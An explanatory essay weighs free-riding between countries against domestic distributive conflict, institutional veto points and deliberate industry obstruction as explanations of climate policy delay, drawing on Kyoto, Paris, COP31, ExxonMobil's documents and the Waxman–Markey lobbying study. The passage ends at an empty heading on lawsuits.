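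The students in Magdeburg had no reason to deny the danger, since the experimenters told them the odds and no one lobbied them. Groups can therefore fail because of incentives alone, but this doesn't show that governments failed for the same reason. The students were spending small sums for themselves, whereas a minister spends other people's money and has to win elections. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, came a little closer to politics by letting group members elect someone to play for them. Voters tended to choose selfish representatives, who refused to give way and so pushed fairer players to make up the shortfall.

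### From Kyoto to Paris

In July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to conclude a climate treaty, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. The resolution advised the president not to sign any agreement that bound developed countries to new emissions limits unless developing countries also accepted scheduled commitments in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy.

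A government worried about free-riders would demand the first condition. The second would rule out a costly treaty even if every other country joined. Byrd represented West Virginia, a coal state. A senator who wanted no treaty at all could safely vote for a condition that China and India were sure to reject. The vote shows that the whole Senate could accept the free-riding argument, but not how many senators would have backed a treaty that met their terms.

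The Kyoto Protocol did not meet them. According to Harstad, it committed 35 countries to cut emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels in its first period, from 2008 to 2012. It set no such targets for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada withdrew in 2011. Barrett pointed out in 1998 that Kyoto had no mechanism to deter free-riders, unlike the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

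Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* that all 36 countries that remained full participants met their obligations, nine of them only by acquiring emission credits from elsewhere. Many former communist countries were far below their limits from the start because their industries had collapsed after 1990. Barrett's model predicts this combination of high compliance, incomplete participation and modest results.

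The negotiators of the Paris Agreement gave up on binding targets. Each government writes its own pledge and is supposed to strengthen it every five years, but faces no penalty for falling short. Almost every country joined. But Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to 'move the needle' on warming* (2025) reports that only 60 parties, which produce 63% of global emissions, had submitted or announced pledges for 2035 by the 30 September 2025 deadline. Most countries were not on course to meet even their 2030 pledges.

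The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. President Biden's administration had pledged to cut emissions 61% below their 2005 level by 2035. The country had achieved a 17% cut when President Trump's administration abandoned the target, according to Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025). The State Department declared that environmental agreements "must not place undue burdens" on the United States.

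### Pledges and emissions in late 2026

UNEP's October 2026 report gives the gap between the goal and the pledges. The Mail & Guardian lists the cuts from 2025 levels in the pathway that overshoots 1.5°C the least.

| Year | Cut on that pathway | Cut if countries carry out their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |

The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (UNEP, 2025) estimated that full implementation of the pledges would limit warming to 2.3–2.5°C. A year later, the estimate is 2.6°C. NDTV quotes one of the newer report's co-authors, who attributes the increase to the US withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions. The gap between pledges and current policies appears to have narrowed, but mainly because UNEP no longer counts the US pledge.

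Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were 10% higher in 2025 than in 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement, according to the Global Carbon Project's *New figures confirm* (2025). They will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, the first decline since 2020, according to Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026). Estimates range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, and Libnanews' *Global CO2 emissions* (2026) explains that most of the expected fall comes from oil, which the war in Iran made scarcer and more expensive, so a treaty can't be credited with that part. Total carbon dioxide emissions are still rising, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, because fires and forest damage have released more, according to dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026).

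In November 2026 the annual UN climate summit, COP31 in Antalya, ended without an overall agreement. Governments argued for almost 50 hours past the deadline over whether the closing text should repeat an earlier commitment to move away from fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected to a draft that left out the commitment (Mail & Guardian, *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, 2026). Delegates did adopt 46 narrower decisions on subjects such as carbon markets and help for poorer countries (Daily Sabah, *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*).

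Free-riding does not explain this collapse well. A country that intends to free-ride can sign a statement that carries no penalty and then ignore it. Governments that fought over the wording for two extra days must have thought it would matter, perhaps to investors or to voters at home.

### Do countries wait for one another?

In a pure prisoner's dilemma, a government does better by abstaining whatever the others do, so it has no reason to watch them. It has strong reason to watch them in a stag hunt, or as a member of Barrett's treaty of four, where the other three will stop cooperating if it leaves. The departures of the United States offer a rough test of whether governments respond to what others do.

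No other country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2025) reports that five years later UNEP expected lower emissions in other countries to outweigh the effect of US policy reversals. NDTV reports that US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's, while those of India, Russia and the European Union fell. One year's emissions are weak evidence about policy, though. India's fossil emissions are projected to rise by 4.4% in 2026 and those of the US to fall by 1.3%.

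If the other members of the Paris Agreement had been cutting emissions only because the United States was, they should have stopped when it left. They may have been making cuts that suited them anyway, in which case little cooperation ever depended on the agreement, and a departure could not destroy much. Or they may care about their reputations, or hope that the United States will return, as it did in 2021.

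Some governments have made explicit conditional offers. In 2007 the European Union promised to cut its emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2020 whatever others did, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never formally adopted the higher target, but its emissions in 2020 were still about 30% below 1990 levels, partly because of the pandemic. The condition made little difference to the result. Many developing countries also attach conditions to their pledges, but these mostly concern money from richer countries, so they are closer to the side payments in Finus and McGinty's model than to a demand for matching cuts.

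Surveys of voters seem at first to conflict. *Improving Public Support for Climate Action through Multilateralism* (Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout, 2022) found that costly climate measures win more support when countries take them together than when one country acts alone. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2014), which surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries, found little enthusiasm for a policy of cutting fossil fuel use if, and only if, other countries did the same. Respondents gave more support to economic sanctions against countries that pollute.

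Both findings can be true. A climate policy becomes more popular when others join, but many people would support it even if nobody else did. Neither finding fits a population of free-riders, who would be no more willing to pay when others paid. Voters who support a policy more because others have joined are probably thinking about fairness or about whether the effort will achieve anything, and assurance that others will act can help with both. However, survey respondents don't have to pay for the policies they endorse, so their answers may overstate what they would accept on a fuel bill.

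### Where the payoffs fit

The free-rider model is most useful for explaining how climate agreements are designed. It gives a reason why governments that share a goal leave out penalties, and why they may comply well with a treaty that requires little. Combined with uncertainty about the threshold, it also explains how total pledges can fall so far below the goal even if everyone understands the danger.

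The free-rider model is worse at predicting how much countries cut their emissions. In its simplest version every country does nothing, yet 35 countries have cut emissions while their economies grew, twice as many as a decade earlier, according to Technology Networks' *Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions Hit Record High in 2025* (2025). *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* reports that projections of warming have fallen from 3–3.5°C since governments adopted the Paris Agreement. The players in Magdeburg also gave about 77 chips, when theory predicted they would give none.

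Some of this progress may be self-interest, since the dilemma disappears once cutting emissions costs a country less than it gains from its own cuts. Solar and wind power have become much cheaper, and Libnanews reports that they will avoid an estimated 4.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, compared with meeting the same demand with fossil fuels. A government that blocks clean power where it already pays for itself isn't free-riding, because it gives up a benefit of its own. A more likely explanation in that case is a conflict within the country between those who gain from the change and those who lose.

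American policy raises the same difficulty. Between 2016 and 2026 it reversed each time the White House changed parties, although the country's share of the benefits from a stable climate and its ability to free-ride changed little. International payoffs cannot explain those reversals, because a new president facing the same payoffs should have acted the same way as the last one. Those payoffs may still help explain why the Senate has never ratified a binding limit on the country's carbon dioxide emissions under presidents of either party.

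## Do domestic interests and institutions explain climate delay better?

When a country's climate policy changes with the party in office, the cause is probably domestic. Many political scientists now explain climate delay as a *distributive conflict*, a struggle within a country between those who gain from a policy and those who lose from it. A coal company opposes a carbon tax because the tax would cost it money, and it would oppose the tax just as strongly if every other country had one.

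### The case against free-riding

Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, tested the free-rider theory using statistics, archives and interviews with political elites. They reasoned that if the theory is right, governments should make their climate policies depend on what other governments do, and should do little until a treaty deals with free-riding. If distributive conflict drives policy instead, governments should act when supporters of climate policy win at home. Aklin and Mildenberger concluded that governments had adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, both with and without such a treaty.

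Some well-known cases fit that conclusion. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990 and Norway and Sweden did so in 1991, before the UN had a climate treaty. The European Union, Japan and Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, the year after President Bush rejected it.

Aklin and Mildenberger also argued that the two theories often predict the same observations. Either could explain the Senate's vote for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, for example. Weak climate policy is therefore poor evidence for either theory.

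Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of collective action make neither of the predictions that Aklin and Mildenberger tested. A variant of the ten-country example shows why. Suppose each country can make a series of cuts that cost it 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, and every cut gives each of the ten countries a benefit of 1. A country will make the first cut because its own benefit exceeds the cost. It will refuse the second because that cut costs 1.5 and returns only 1 to the country, although the ten countries together would gain 10. Free-riding therefore explains why the country stops after the first cut, even though it makes that cut without a treaty and regardless of what the others do.

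Domestic conflict fits into the same example. A government under pressure from coal owners might give the costs more weight, and one allied with solar companies might give them less.

| How the government counts the costs | Cuts it makes |
|---|---|
| At three times their value | 0 |
| At their true value | 1 |
| At half their value | 2 |
| Best for all ten countries together | 10 |

With these numbers, an election can move a country between zero and two cuts, and free-riding accounts for most of the remaining gap to ten. Drawing on Kennard and Schnakenberg's comment, Melnick (2025) similarly concludes in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* that disagreement within countries is compatible with free-riding between them.

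Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) replied to Kennard and Schnakenberg in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. Kennard and Schnakenberg are right about the logic, but their defence makes the free-rider theory harder to test. If the theory allows governments to act without a treaty and doesn't require them to respond to one another, the only evidence left for it is the cuts they would have made if they could not free-ride, which nobody can observe.

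### How governments respond to one another

The pledges governments made for Paris in 2015 and updated for the Glasgow summit in 2021 allow a sharper test. If governments free-ride, those whose partners made strong pledges in 2015 should have weakened their own. If only domestic conflict matters, partners' pledges should have made no difference. Rowan (2025), in *From Gridlock to Ratchet*, compared 112 countries, of which 73 strengthened their pledges and 30 weakened them. Countries tended to pledge more in 2021 if the governments they worked with most in international organisations had made strong pledges in 2015. The result became statistically uncertain when Rowan allowed for differences between regions.

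Melnick found a similar pattern in the policies governments adopted. He used an index that scores the strictness of environmental policy in 40 countries from 0 to 6. A one-point rise in the average score of the other countries preceded a rise of about 0.86 points in a country's own score. He suggests that governments learn from one another's policies that a green economy can be profitable. He warns that these correlations do not establish a cause. For instance, a fall in the price of solar panels could have led every country to adopt stricter policies.

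Both studies are evidence against the claim that governments ignore one another and against the simplest free-rider models, in which one country's effort gives others a reason to do less. *Chapter 14*, from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, likewise associates participation in international agreements with the adoption of national climate policies.

Governments give mixed explanations. In *Exploring the problem structure of policy making*, Aldal analysed UN summit speeches and domestic press releases from 2021 and 2022 by five states that raised their pledges in 2022: Australia, Norway, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. All five used the language of both collective action and domestic conflict. They used collective-action language more in international statements than in domestic ones, and more in 2022 than in 2021. The two democracies, Australia and Norway, referred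 to domestic conflict more often than the other three.

This is weak evidence about motives, because ministers have an obvious reason to talk about cooperation at a UN summit and have to answer miners and motorists at home. The study also covers only states that raised their pledges, so it can't show why others didn't.

### Oil fields and beaches

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) describes distributive conflict as changing over time, rather than as the same coal owners facing the same environmentalists every year. It divides owners into those whose assets cause warming, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants, and those whose assets warming threatens, such as coastal property and fisheries. "Assets" includes labour, so a coal miner's skills count. Each group wants policies that protect its own assets, and those policies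 reduce the value of the other group's.

In the model, valuable assets bring political power. Their owners can pay for lobbying, and politicians hesitate to damage a large industry even if nobody lobbies them. One year's policy therefore affects who is strong enough to win the next year.

Suppose oil owners hold assets worth 60 and coastal owners hold 40. Each year the richer group sets policy, which cuts the other group's assets by a tenth. After two years the oil owners still have 60 and the coastal owners have 32.4. If cheap electric cars then reduce the oil assets to 30, the coastal owners take control of policy, and the feedback that protected the oil owners now adds to their losses by cutting their assets by a tenth each year.

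Colgan, Green and Hale call the conflict "existential" when a group could completely lose something of central importance to it. People can then fight over whose way of life will survive, and a compromise over money may not satisfy them.

Owners can also change sides on climate policy. Some carmakers that once resisted it now support it because they expect to profit from electric cars. Switching is harder if an asset has only one use. An investment fund can sell its oil shares in a day, but Saudi Arabia cannot leave the oil business without a huge loss. Norway has reduced its exposure by putting oil income into a fund that invests in other assets.

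The model helps distinguish free-riding from obstruction. A free-rider wants other countries to cut emissions because it shares the benefit, so it has no reason to discourage them. An oil exporter may want nobody to cut. If each cut by another country gives the exporter a climate benefit of 1 but costs it 2 in lost sales, the exporter loses a net 1 whenever another country acts. Colgan, Green and Hale interpret Saudi Arabia's efforts to undermine a scientific report on 1.5°C as this kind of obstruction.

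The weaker half of the model concerns the people whom warming threatens. An E-International Relations essay finds little evidence that they have shaped policy. Much of the Netherlands lies below sea level, but its climate policy has been rather tepid. The Maldives has campaigned effectively at the UN but has done little at home. *From a cultural to a distributive issue* (Schwander and Fischer, 2024) adds another group, the people who profit from climate policy itself. Renewable energy employed 12.7 million people worldwide in 2021. Their gains can be immediate, as when a subsidy brings a solar installer more work this year, while homeowners near the coast may not know that their houses are at risk.

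Asset revaluation explains climate delay mainly by incentives. If the owner of a coal mine sells it, the buyer then has the same reason to oppose a carbon tax. But ownership doesn't determine how people defend their assets. An owner might openly ask for compensation or pay to mislead the public about the science.

### Concentrated losers and dispersed winners

The political scientist James Q. Wilson built on Olson's work to explain why small groups often defeat policies that would benefit a whole country. People organise when they have a lot at stake, so a policy that costs a few people a great deal and helps everyone a little gives only its opponents a strong reason to organise.

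Bełchatów, a Polish town of about 60,000 people, is an example. One company runs its coal mine and power plants and directly employs 8,000 people. The plants produce about 20% of Poland's electricity. Suppose closing the complex would cost each worker €20,000 a year and benefit each of Poland's 37 million people by €10. The benefits would total €370 million a year and the costs €160 million, but workers would campaign to keep their €20,000, while hardly anyone would campaign to gain €10. Coal and power are also part of the town's identity. Bełchatów venerates St Barbara, the patron saint of miners, and its logo is an "on" button.

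In principle, the winners could compensate the workers in full and still be €210 million better off. Schwander and Fischer report that support for climate policy rises when governments compensate the losers. But the workers would have to trust future governments to keep paying, and would have little power to insist on it once the mine had closed.

The incentives are enough to explain why the workers resist, since almost anyone with the same job and mortgage would. Companies have more choice. The British Academy's *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* notes that fossil fuel producers can pass the cost of a climate policy on to consumers or lobby to prevent the policy.

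International competition matters more to some of these companies than to others. Rowan points out that a steelmaker that fears cheap imports might accept a carbon price if its foreign rivals paid one too. A coal company would lose its market either way. Domestic opposition to climate policy can therefore result partly from a collective action problem between countries.

### Veto points

A *veto point* is a stage at which a person or body can stop a proposal. A law passes only if its supporters win at every veto point, so opponents can block it by winning at one.

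In June 2009 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions by 219 votes to 212. In the Senate, supporters needed 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, and in July 2010 the Democratic leaders gave up without holding a vote. In 2021 the Democrats tried a budget procedure that required only a simple majority. They held half the seats, so they needed all their senators. Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who earned money from a coal business he had founded, made them drop a programme that would have paid utilities to switch to clean power. In August 2022 he voted for a different law, which provided about $370 billion for energy and climate measures.

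The rules explain why Manchin had so much power, but not how he used it. Any senator from a coal state would have felt pressure to protect coal. Robert Byrd, the co-sponsor of the Byrd–Hagel resolution, held Manchin's seat until 2010. In December 2009 he told the coal industry to stop denying climate science, although he still opposed the House bill. Byrd was then 92 and would not face another election until 2012, so he may have felt freer to speak. The comparison suggests that incentives mattered, but it also shows that a senator in that seat had some choice.

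Veto points can also protect a climate law from repeal. They make change harder in either direction, which favours fossil fuels as long as fossil fuels are the status quo.

### Short electoral terms

Climate policy usually imposes its costs before its benefits arrive. Suppose a measure costs a country 2 a year for ten years and then brings a gain of 5 a year. Over thirty years the country has a net gain of 80, but a government that adopts the measure and serves a four-year term sees only a loss of 8. Schwander and Fischer cite work by Jared Finnegan, who argues that politicians delay such investments because they fear a backlash from the voters and interest groups that lose from them.

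In 2019 Justin Trudeau's Liberal government in Canada introduced a carbon charge on fuel in provinces without a comparable scheme. It returned most of the money to households, and Canada's budget watchdog found that most families received more in rebates than they paid directly in the charge. The charge became unpopular anyway. Mark Carney, who had long supported carbon pricing as a central banker, became prime minister in March 2025 and cut the consumer charge to zero from 1 April. The Liberals won the election on 28 April.

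Carney's decision is strong evidence for an incentive explanation, because he had supported the kind of policy he removed. This mechanism can work without obstruction, but opponents can strengthen it, and Canada's Conservatives had campaigned against the charge for years. Schwander and Fischer note that voters may not understand or believe in carbon tax rebates, even though rebates increase support in survey experiments.

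Short electoral terms don't make climate policy impossible. Sweden introduced its carbon tax in 1991, when it elected its parliament every three years, and later governments raised the tax several times. Trudeau's party won the elections of 2019 and 2021 with the carbon charge in place. Short terms hinder climate policy most when the opposition promises to repeal it, because voters can then vote to avoid the early costs.

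### The consensus rule

Governments have never agreed on a voting rule for UN climate summits. They drafted one in the 1990s, but Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters objected to majority decisions. The summits therefore decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no government maintains a formal objection. If each of 194 governments had an independent 99% chance of accepting a text, all would accept it only about 14% of the time. Real governments bargain and give way under pressure, so they agree more often, but the calculation shows how much a few objectors can matter.

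At COP30 in Brazil in 2025, more than 80 countries wanted a stronger commitment to move away from fossil fuels. *Final deal at Cop30 stops short of commitment* (Bardsley, 2025) reports that some oil producers strongly opposed it, and the final text left the commitment out. The summit's president instead announced separate road maps on fossil fuels and deforestation.

A year later, at COP31, both sides used the rule. Vasilopoulos reports in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* that Russia and a group of 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia were the main opponents of any reference to phasing out fossil fuels. The European Union and its allies refused to accept a text without one, and the summit was the first since Copenhagen in 2009 to end without an overarching agreement.

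Governments disagreed about money as well as fossil fuels. The New Indian Express' *COP-out* also blames rich countries for resisting measurable promises of money for poorer ones. At COP30, governments had called for tripling the money that helps poorer countries adapt to warming, but in Antalya they could not agree on the baseline for the increase, according to the Mail & Guardian. Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reports that the European Union also objected to accepting a weak text merely to preserve consensus.

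The consensus rule leaves more room for deliberate obstruction than the other four mechanisms. Oil revenue explains why Saudi Arabia objects, and another government with the same reserves might well do the same. But the exporters also helped keep the rule that gives their objections such force. Jessica Green's *Global Climate Policy beyond the Paris Agreement* (2023) argues that the UN's climate rules take too little account of such obstruction.

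Majority voting might not have changed much. Eighty countries are fewer than half of 194, and a majority cannot make a large emitter obey a decision it rejects. Governments also agreed to move away from fossil fuels at COP28 in 2023 under the consensus rule. Ana Toni, the chief executive of COP30, pointed out that countries don't need consensus to carry out what they have already agreed. The rule therefore explains weak summit texts better than it explains high emissions.

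### Carbon lock-in

*Carbon lock-in* is the tendency of existing plants, equipment and skills to keep an economy on fossil fuels even when a new system would be cheaper to build. Suppose electricity from a new coal plant costs €70 per megawatt-hour, including construction, and electricity from new solar panels and batteries costs €50. A country starting from nothing will build the solar panels and batteries, but a country that already has a coal plant will keep burning coal, because it has already spent the construction money and can run the plant for €40.

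Closing such plants early destroys wealth their owners expected to keep. Colgan, Green and Hale cite an estimate that holding warming to 2°C could make $4 trillion of the fossil fuel industry's investments worthless. Plant owners therefore fight closure or ask for payment. In 2020 Germany passed a law to end coal power by 2038 and agreed to pay companies that burn lignite, a particularly dirty form of coal, up to €4.35 billion.

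A few weeks before parliament passed the law, a large new coal plant, Datteln 4, began operating commercially. A government commission had advised against opening new coal plants, but compensating the owner of a finished plant would have been expensive, so the government let it run.

Lock-in can slow change even if everyone involved accepts the science and obeys the law. It can also be deliberate, since a company that expects compensation for closing a plant has an extra reason to build one. That probably doesn't explain Datteln 4, because construction began in 2007, long before Germany planned to pay for coal closures.

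## How much climate delay was deliberately produced?

The strongest intent-based account of climate delay concerns fossil fuel companies and their allies. Unlike a miner who openly opposes a carbon tax to keep his job, they allegedly knew that fossil fuels were warming the planet and spent decades encouraging the public to doubt it. There is good evidence of what some of these companies knew and told the public, but much less evidence of how far climate policy would have advanced if they had been honest.

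In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the method of casting doubt on scientific evidence to the tobacco industry. Cigarette companies only had to make the dangers of smoking look uncertain, because legislators would then wait for an answer and smokers would go on smoking. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo. Oreskes and Conway argued that a handful of scientists later used the same method against the evidence on acid rain, the ozone hole, second-hand smoke and global warming. One was the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. He had run a research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, and in 1984 he helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that later disputed climate science.

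Oreskes and Conway portray the leading figures as Cold War scientists motivated less by money than by fear that environmental regulation would lead to socialism. In their account, these scientists misled the public on purpose because they sincerely believed that the remedy was worse than the problem. The book therefore supports a mixture of the intent-based and belief-based accounts. The case against the companies depends more on the companies' own files.

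### Exxon's research and Mobil's advertisements

The best-documented company is ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999. In 2015 journalists published internal Exxon papers on global warming, some from the 1970s. ExxonMobil accused its critics of cherry-picking and invited people to read all the documents. Supran and Oreskes did so for their 2017 paper, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*.

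They examined 187 documents and recorded whether each acknowledged that global warming is real and caused by humans, doubted it, did both, or took no position. They treated doubts about whether the planet was warming as reasonable up to 1990, and doubts about the human role up to 1995, because the IPCC reached its conclusions on each point in those years. Both authors independently coded a sample of 36 documents and agreed on the overall position of 89% of them.

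| Type of document | Took a position | Share of those that acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 47 of 72 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 20 of 32 | 80% |
| Other publications | 35 of 47 | 66% |
| Advertisements in *The New York Times* | 26 of 36 | 12% |

The advertisements were short essays that the company paid to place on the newspaper's opinion page. Of those that took a position, 81% expressed only doubt. Mobil ran nine such advertisements in 1997, the year of the Kyoto conference. In one, the company said that scientists could not predict with certainty whether temperatures would rise at all. Overall, 64% of the advertisements questioned whether anyone could stop global warming at an acceptable cost, compared with 3% of the peer-reviewed papers. Each advertisement appeared in a newspaper with millions of readers, while the typical peer-reviewed paper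 had 21 citations.

The 80% figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without that allowance, 17% of the documents simply acknowledged human-caused warming, 61% combined acknowledgement with doubt, and 22% expressed only doubt. Almost all the internal documents date from before 1990, whereas the advertisements ran from 1989 to 2004, so some of the contrast may reflect changes in the science. The comparison with the peer-reviewed papers avoids this problem, because company scientists published papers accepting human-caused warming in the late 1990s and early 2000s, the same years that the advertisements cast doubt on it.

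The files also contain evidence of intent. A 1980 communications plan targeted "opinion leaders who are not scientists", and by 1988–89 Exxon planned to "emphasize the uncertainty" in scientific conclusions about the greenhouse effect.

### The company's own forecasts

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares warming projections by the company's scientists with the warming that followed. It covers 16 projections in documents from 1977 to 2003, 12 of them from models that company scientists had built or run, mostly with academic partners. A projection passed if its difference from the observed warming was within the statistical uncertainty. Ten of the 16 passed (63%). Several were high and low versions of the same forecast. Counting each graph or table once, 10 of 12 passed (83%).

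They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of assuming no warming at all. If the planet warmed by 0.20°C a decade and a projection gave 0.15°C, its error would be a quarter of the error from assuming no warming, so it would score 75%. The company's projections scored 67% on average. Eighteen projections by academic and government scientists had averaged 69%.

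Exxon's scientists estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable in about 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, the IPCC reported that it had detected a human influence on the climate. Yet in 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions.

The accuracy of Exxon's 1982 forecast weakens any claim that the company's own research gave it special grounds for doubt. It doesn't show that managers trusted the forecast at the time, since nobody could check it for decades. If Exxon knew about as much as government scientists, governments could have acted without seeing its files, which limits how much of the delay secrecy can explain. Supran and Oreskes accept that the company contributed to climate science and did not suppress it, but they accuse it of misleading people who don't read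 scientific journals.

### What the company disputes

ExxonMobil rejects that charge. Vijay Swarup, one of its vice presidents, objected that the 2017 study covered less than 3% of the company's advertisements in *The New York Times* and blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil. The second objection is more serious. Before the merger, Mobil ran the advertisements, while most of the well-known internal papers came from Exxon, so the study could have been comparing what one company knew with what another said.

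Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, answered that at most 4% of the advertisements took any position on global warming. They had since examined 1,448 advertisements and found that the larger sample strengthened their conclusion. They also presented a 1983 report, written more than a decade before Mobil's 1997 advertisements, in which Mobil staff described estimates that a doubling of carbon dioxide could warm the planet by 1.7–3.3°C. The staff noted considerable uncertainty but warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels.

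Both sides have a stake in the dispute. ExxonMobil paid an academic to write a critical review of the 2017 study to use in defending itself against lawsuits. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the study, and Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the cases against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in those companies. But the documents are public, so readers can check the quotations.

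It is harder to know whether executives believed the advertisements. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2015 that Mobil's engineers had allowed for half a metre of sea-level rise from global warming when they planned a gas project off Nova Scotia in 1996. So Mobil took precautions for its own equipment before its advertisements argued that the science was too uncertain for governments to require them. This does not prove that executives disbelieved the advertisements, because cautious engineers also plan for dangers that are merely possible.

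### Organised obstruction

In 1989 oil, coal and car companies and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against binding limits on emissions. A primer on climate science written for the coalition in 1995, with Mobil as a co-author, rejected the arguments of contrarian scientists as unconvincing. At the time, the coalition was telling journalists and politicians that scientists did not understand the role of greenhouse gases well. *The New York Times* reported in 2009 that the coalition's managers had removed the passage on the contrarians' arguments before distributing the primer. This is among the clearest evidence of an organisation publicly promoting doubts that its own advisers had rejected.

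The coalition's achievements are less clear. In June 2001, US State Department officials prepared talking points for a meeting with its members. The notes partly credited the coalition's advice for President Bush's decision to reject the Kyoto Protocol. But officials have reason to flatter their guests, and the Senate had voted 95–0 against a treaty on similar terms four years earlier. Several large members, including BP, Shell and Ford, had left by 2001, and the coalition closed in 2002.

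*Climate Obstruction: A Global Assessment* (2025), a book by more than 100 scholars, makes the broadest case that delay was deliberate. The Climate Social Science Network, the Brown University research group that produced it, summarises the book as arguing that climate policy "has been sabotaged". The book covers 49 countries, according to Mongabay India's *Obstruction tactics delay climate action says global assessment* (2025). Most of those who obstruct climate policy now question how serious the problem is, attack the proposed solutions, or exaggerate how green their own businesses are, rather than deny that the climate is changing. Its chapter *How Coal, Utilities, and Transportation Impede Climate Action* (2025) reports important differences between industries and regions.

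The word "obstruction" can make it seem easier than it is to conclude that climate delay was deliberate. CAAD's *Climate Obstruction* defines it as "intentional actions and efforts to slow or block policies" that match the scientific consensus. All obstruction is deliberate under that definition, so researchers have to establish intent before they use the word. A list of efforts to block policy also doesn't show how often they succeeded. The Climate Social Science Network points out that as many as 89% of people want more climate action from their leaders, and blames industry for the gap between what people want and actual policy. But many people who want more action also oppose a charge on their own fuel, as Canada's government found.

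### The lobbying against one bill

To measure the effect of lobbying, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode did this in 2019 for the Waxman–Markey bill, a proposed emissions cap that failed in the US Senate in 2010. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying over the bill, about 14% of all US lobbying spending at the time.

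In *Political lobbying and climate policy*, Meng explains that the researchers first had to work out which companies stood to gain or lose from the bill. They compared share prices with a betting market's daily estimate of the bill's chance of becoming law, rather than relying on what the companies said. If a company's shares fell by 1% relative to the stock market whenever the bill's chance rose by 10 percentage points, investors expected the law to cost the company about 10% of its value.

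Companies with more at stake in the Waxman–Markey climate bill spent more on lobbying. The expected winners outspent the expected losers, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. Meng and Rode put these results into a model in which each company lobbies for its own profit. Their main result, given in EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, is that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%.

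An earlier estimate had put the global cost of the bill's failure at $467 billion (Gabbatiss, 2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*). Meng and Rode attributed 13% of that, about $60 billion, to lobbying.

The bill would thus have had a 45% chance of failing if no company had lobbied, rather than 58%. If lobbying never rescued a bill that would otherwise have failed, 13 of every 58 failures, or about 22%, would not have happened without it. On these figures, lobbying was a substantial cause, but given that the bill failed, it would probably have failed without lobbying too. Meng lists other causes, including the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which left the Democrats without their 60th vote, and President Obama's decision to put health care first.

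The calculation assumes that the betting market estimated the bill's chances well and that investors understood how it would affect each company. It also leaves out private companies and campaign groups, which have no share price. Publicly traded firms accounted for about 86% of the lobbying expenditure, according to Contrary Magazine's *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*. The 13-point figure is therefore less certain than the finding that the losers lobbied more effectively.

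The study may understate the effect of deception, because it covers only the lobbying over this bill. If years of advertising had already made senators and voters more doubtful, the advertising had reduced the bill's chance of passing before the lobbying began. Supran and Oreskes cite an experiment in which reading an ExxonMobil advertisement changed how much importance people gave to particular issues, but nobody has worked out how many votes in Congress such changes affected.

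The study is also about lobbying in general, most of which involves no deception. Among the companies expected to lose from the bill, FedEx spent the most, at $35.8 million, and a delivery company doesn't need secret climate research to know that more expensive fuel will raise its costs. Meng and Rode calculated that giving more free emission permits to the right companies would have reduced opposition and improved the bill's chances. If they are right, companies would have dropped much of their opposition in exchange for permits, as an incentive-based account would predict.

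### The lawsuits

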